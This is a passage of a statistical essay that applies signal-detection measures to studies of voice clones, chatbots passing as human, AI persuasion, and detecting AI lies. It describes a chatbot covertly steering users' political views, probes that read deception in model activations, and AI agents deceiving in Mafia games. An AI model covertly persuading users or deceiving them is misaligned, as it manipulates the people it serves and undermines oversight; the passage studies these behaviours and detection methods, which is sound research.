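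Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used the same company's cloning tool and found much less sensitivity. Each of their three experiments had 50 British listeners and used one sentence from each of 40 human voices. The AI voices in each experiment were clones of those 40 people, generic voices that the researchers had requested by gender, age and accent, or a mix of the two.

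| Experiment | AI voices called AI | Human voices called AI | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% | 0.7 (from the averages) |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in a mixed set | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | 59% | 19% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices in a mixed set | 61% | 28% | 0.9 (from the averages) |

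For the last row, Lavan and colleagues published a d′ of 2.93, which is probably an error. Listeners that sensitive could not have mistaken 39% of the generic voices for human and 28% of the human voices for AI.

The two results for clones are nearly the same, but only one is significant in a difference test. The d′ of 0.10 was not significant (p = .10), and Lavan and colleagues wrote that listeners had "no sensitivity". The d′ of 0.13 was significant (p = .018). Both results pass a similarity test with a margin of 0.25, which corresponds to 57% correct in 2-AFC. Their 90% intervals, calculated from the published standard deviations, run from about 0 to 0.20 and from 0.04 to 0.22. These intervals allow for differences between listeners but not between voices, even though some clones sounded much less real than their originals and others sounded more real.

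The researchers prepared their recordings differently, which may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Lavan and colleagues gave the cloning tool about four minutes of speech per person. They replaced clips with audible flaws and removed breaths and background noise from both the human and AI recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded themselves through a web application and gave some unscripted answers. The d′ of about 0.1 therefore applies to single, cleaned-up sentences. A telephone call gives listeners more speech to judge, and Barrington and colleagues found that accuracy rose with clip length. Their clips averaged about five seconds, while the fake call in President Biden's voice that voters received in January 2024 lasted 40 seconds.

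Lavan and colleagues' results also show why cloned voices must be compared with human voices judged in the same session. Listeners called the same 40 human recordings human 81% of the time when they were mixed with generic AI voices, 62% when mixed with clones and 72% when mixed with both.

Brief training in spotting AI voices may not help the bank's customers much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, such training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices, but the listeners got no better at telling those voices from real ones.

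### Judges who don't know they are judges

In the tests of real against AI voices, everyone knew beforehand that some were artificial. People who answer the phone don't have that warning. In Kober and colleagues' experiment, warned chat partners were right about 85% of the time and unwarned ones 52%, which suggests that a warning makes a great difference. But the experiment had only 21 participants. Counting one answer per person, as Ramos does, the 95% intervals are 65% to 95% with the warning and 32% to 72% without it. Even if all 21 women contributed to both figures, the true gap could be under 10 points or nearly 60. The experiment is reasonable evidence that warnings help, but it only very weakly supports the idea that unwarned people are guessing.

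*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of unwarned people. The researchers placed 786 people in three-member teams that solved a task by text chat. In many teams, one or both of the other members were AI agents. The researchers waited until afterwards to ask participants whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. Participants identified 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI. The d′ was 0.12, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.26.

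That interval supports a claim of similarity with a margin of 0.3, at least for short team tasks. But in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), questioners in a Turing test, who knew what they were looking for, distinguished human answers from AI answers better than chance.

Yan and colleagues describe their participants' tendency to answer "human" as slight, because a measure called β was 1.065, close to its neutral value of 1. But β depends on sensitivity as well as on the criterion:

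```
β = e^(c × d′)
```

When d′ is near zero, β is near 1 however strongly people lean towards one answer. The criterion was about 0.54, a strong lean towards "human", or at least away from "AI", since "not sure" counts as not answering "AI". This agrees with a study reported in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026), in which people assumed that a human had written a message unless told otherwise.

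Participants did rate AI teammates slightly lower than human ones on humanness (5.1 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale) and on trust, and both differences were highly significant. The gap in humanness is about 0.18 standard deviations, well within the interval for d′. Software that analysed the conversations could distinguish humans from AI with high accuracy.

Yan and colleagues' data can't support another of their conclusions, that the average didn't mask a minority of skilled detectors, because each person judged only two teammates. In the all-human teams and those with two AI agents, both teammates were the same kind, so these participants had no chance to tell humans from AI.

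Laboratory tests with warned judges may therefore understate how often a deception would work. If Barrington and colleagues' listeners had leaned towards "human" as strongly as Yan and colleagues' participants, they would have caught 43% of the clones instead of 61%, with the same d′. People who aren't looking for a fake probably also pay less attention to the voice, which would lower d′. But targets of a telephone scam have clues that no recording contains, such as an unknown number or an urgent request for money, and they can hang up and call the daughter back.

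Whoever makes a claim should choose between warned and unwarned judges so that the claim is harder to support. A seller who claims that a voice is indistinguishable from a human's should warn listeners, because testing only unwarned ones makes the claim too easy to support. An evaluator who claims that victims would notice should leave participants unwarned and give them another reason for the conversation. Before asking participants where the voice came from, the evaluator can count how many voiced a suspicion or acted on one. A second group that talks to real people provides the false alarm rate. Each participant can give only one such judgment, because asking the question warns them, and the researcher has to explain the deception afterwards.

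### Persuasion doesn't depend on passing

Some outcomes depend heavily on whether people recognize a chatbot. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes two online studies in which participants felt close to a chatbot especially when they didn't know it was one.

Persuasion seems to depend much less on passing as human. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". The conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognized the AI. An AI can therefore persuade people without passing as human. Passing as human also doesn't guarantee persuasion, since a chatbot could perfectly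 imitate an unpersuasive person.

A claim about persuasion needs a test of the change in opinion or behavior. Let A be the average change after a conversation with the AI, P the average change after one with a person, and m the margin:

```
AI at least nearly as persuasive     null: A − P ≤ −m     reject if the lower limit is above −m
AI hardly more persuasive            null: A − P ≥ m      reject if the upper limit is below m
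```

The tests use the limits of the 90% interval for A − P. A charity that wants to replace its canvassers with a chatbot should have to pass the first, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. A developer who says a chatbot adds no risk beyond that of human persuaders should have to pass the second.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides data for such tests from 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to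 £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Comparison | AI's advantage in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and random laypeople | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| AI and the best laypeople from a tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| AI and professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
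| AI and elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| AI and coached elite debaters | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Slowed-down AI and coached elite debaters | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |

The AI passes a non-inferiority test against every group, because the lower limits in the first five rows are all above zero. A developer could not use these results to argue that the AI is hardly more persuasive than an expert.

For the last row, the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. They report no significant difference (p = .96), and the 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.4, so the two were equally persuasive to within two points, about a fifth of the debaters' effect. The researchers also call the debaters' performance before and after coaching "statistically indistinguishable", but the evidence for this is much weaker. The estimated gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5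 to 2.5, so coaching may have added more than two points to an effect of about eight.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI. They also didn't ask participants what they thought, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Many probably guessed, since the unrestricted AI sent nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive, a drop of almost a third.

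The likely reason is that the slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Slowing the AI down is fair when testing its skill at choosing arguments, but not when testing how persuasive it would be in a real campaign, which would run it at full speed.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

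The result of a non-inferiority test can depend on how long after the conversation the researcher measures the outcome. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI still led by 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. With a margin of three points, a developer could truthfully say that the AI's lasting effect was hardly greater than a person's. The researcher therefore has to specify when the outcome will be measured as well as the size of the margin.

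### A persuader that almost nobody noticed

In all these conversations, participants had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that people hadn't asked for. They built a chatbot for everyday use and assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

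All participants knew that the chatbot was an AI, but the researchers hid its intent. Users with the covert persuader rated the chatbot only 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them than the control group did. For the open conversation, the gap was 1.55 standard deviations.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion, which was hard to notice, moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation, where the persuasion was obvious, moved them by 0.36. On a question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

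This is partly because the topic seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.07 standard deviations, and a passing remark is a weaker argument than a whole conversation about the subject.

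The study rules out some effects of covert persuasion but does not establish that it is harmless. On the general opinion scale, the 95% interval for the effect ends at 0.07 standard deviations, which rules out an effect of 0.1. On the $1,500 question, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the study does not meet the two-point margin that would be appropriate for a referendum two points could decide. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could matter in a close election. They also expect weaker effects on more polarized issues, but a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive than theirs was under its restrained instructions.

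### True statements and lies from the same model

Recognizing that an AI wrote a text and detecting a lie in it are separate tasks, and a judge can be good at one and bad at the other. In a test of lie detection, all the statements, true and false, should come from the same model, so that judges can't identify the lies by recognizing AI style.

Researchers can then use the same signal detection formulas as before. H becomes the share of false statements that judges call false, and F the share of true statements that they call false. Suppose a model gives 100 true and 100 false answers, and readers reject 40 of the false ones and 25 of the true ones. Their d′ of 0.42 means they have some ability to tell the two apart, and their c of 0.46 means they lean strongly towards believing what they read.

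Researchers who study lying use different names for these quantities. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) lists deception accuracy (40% in the example), truth accuracy (75%) and truth-bias, the share of all messages that people judge true (67.5%). Truth-bias is an imperfect substitute for c, because it falls when people get better at rejecting lies, even if they believe as many true statements as before. Studies of misinformation often reverse the labels. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, for example, counts a correctly identified true statement as a hit, so its c has the opposite sign.

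In studies of fake reviews, it is easy to confuse recognising AI writing with detecting deception. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people and language models tried to tell real product reviews from fake ones written by language models, and both tended to judge reviews as real. In such a test, a judge who recognises a chatbot's style scores as well as one who spots a false claim about the product. To separate the two abilities, a researcher needs people and an AI to each write both honest and dishonest reviews.

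Simple classifiers called probes can sometimes distinguish a language model's lies from its honest answers using the model's internal activity. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) trained probes on the activity of models generating arguments for either correct or plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time on versions trained for step-by-step reasoning. If the two kinds of argument were equally common and the probes favored neither, accuracies of 70–80% and more than 90% correspond to d′ values of about 1.0–1.7 and more than 2.5.

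Accuracy alone doesn't establish a probe's false alarm rate. If lies are rare, most of the probe's warnings could be wrong, like the lecturers' accusations. A company that wants to rely on a probe therefore has to show that its false alarm rate on ordinary answers is very low.

The probes' success also doesn't mean that readers could do the same, because readers see only the text. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. These results suggest very low sensitivity, but d′ can't be calculated from them because participants did not judge individual claims. Many of the inaccurate claims may also have been mistakes rather than lies.

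In most tests of AI deception, judges can succeed by spotting false statements rather than deceit. A false statement is a lie only if the model has some internal sign that it is false, or instructions to mislead. A judge who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject "Sydney" without detecting any deceit. A good test therefore includes honest mistakes from the same model. If judges flag these as often as the lies, they are checking facts, which is useful but doesn't help them catch lies about things they can't check.

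Games with hidden roles avoid this difficulty, because no outside knowledge reveals who is lying. In Mafia, a few players secretly work against the rest. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) had a language model read transcripts and pick out the mafia. It did better than chance with both human and AI players, but it did worse with AI players than with humans, and the researchers conclude that AI agents deceive better than people do. They also note that the AI players wrote much more, so the long transcripts may have overwhelmed the detector. To help decide between these explanations, the researchers could add an obvious slip by a mafia player to both kinds of transcript as a positive control, and check whether the detector finds it equally often. If it misses more of the slips in the long AI transcripts, its lower score there is weak evidence that the AI players lie better.
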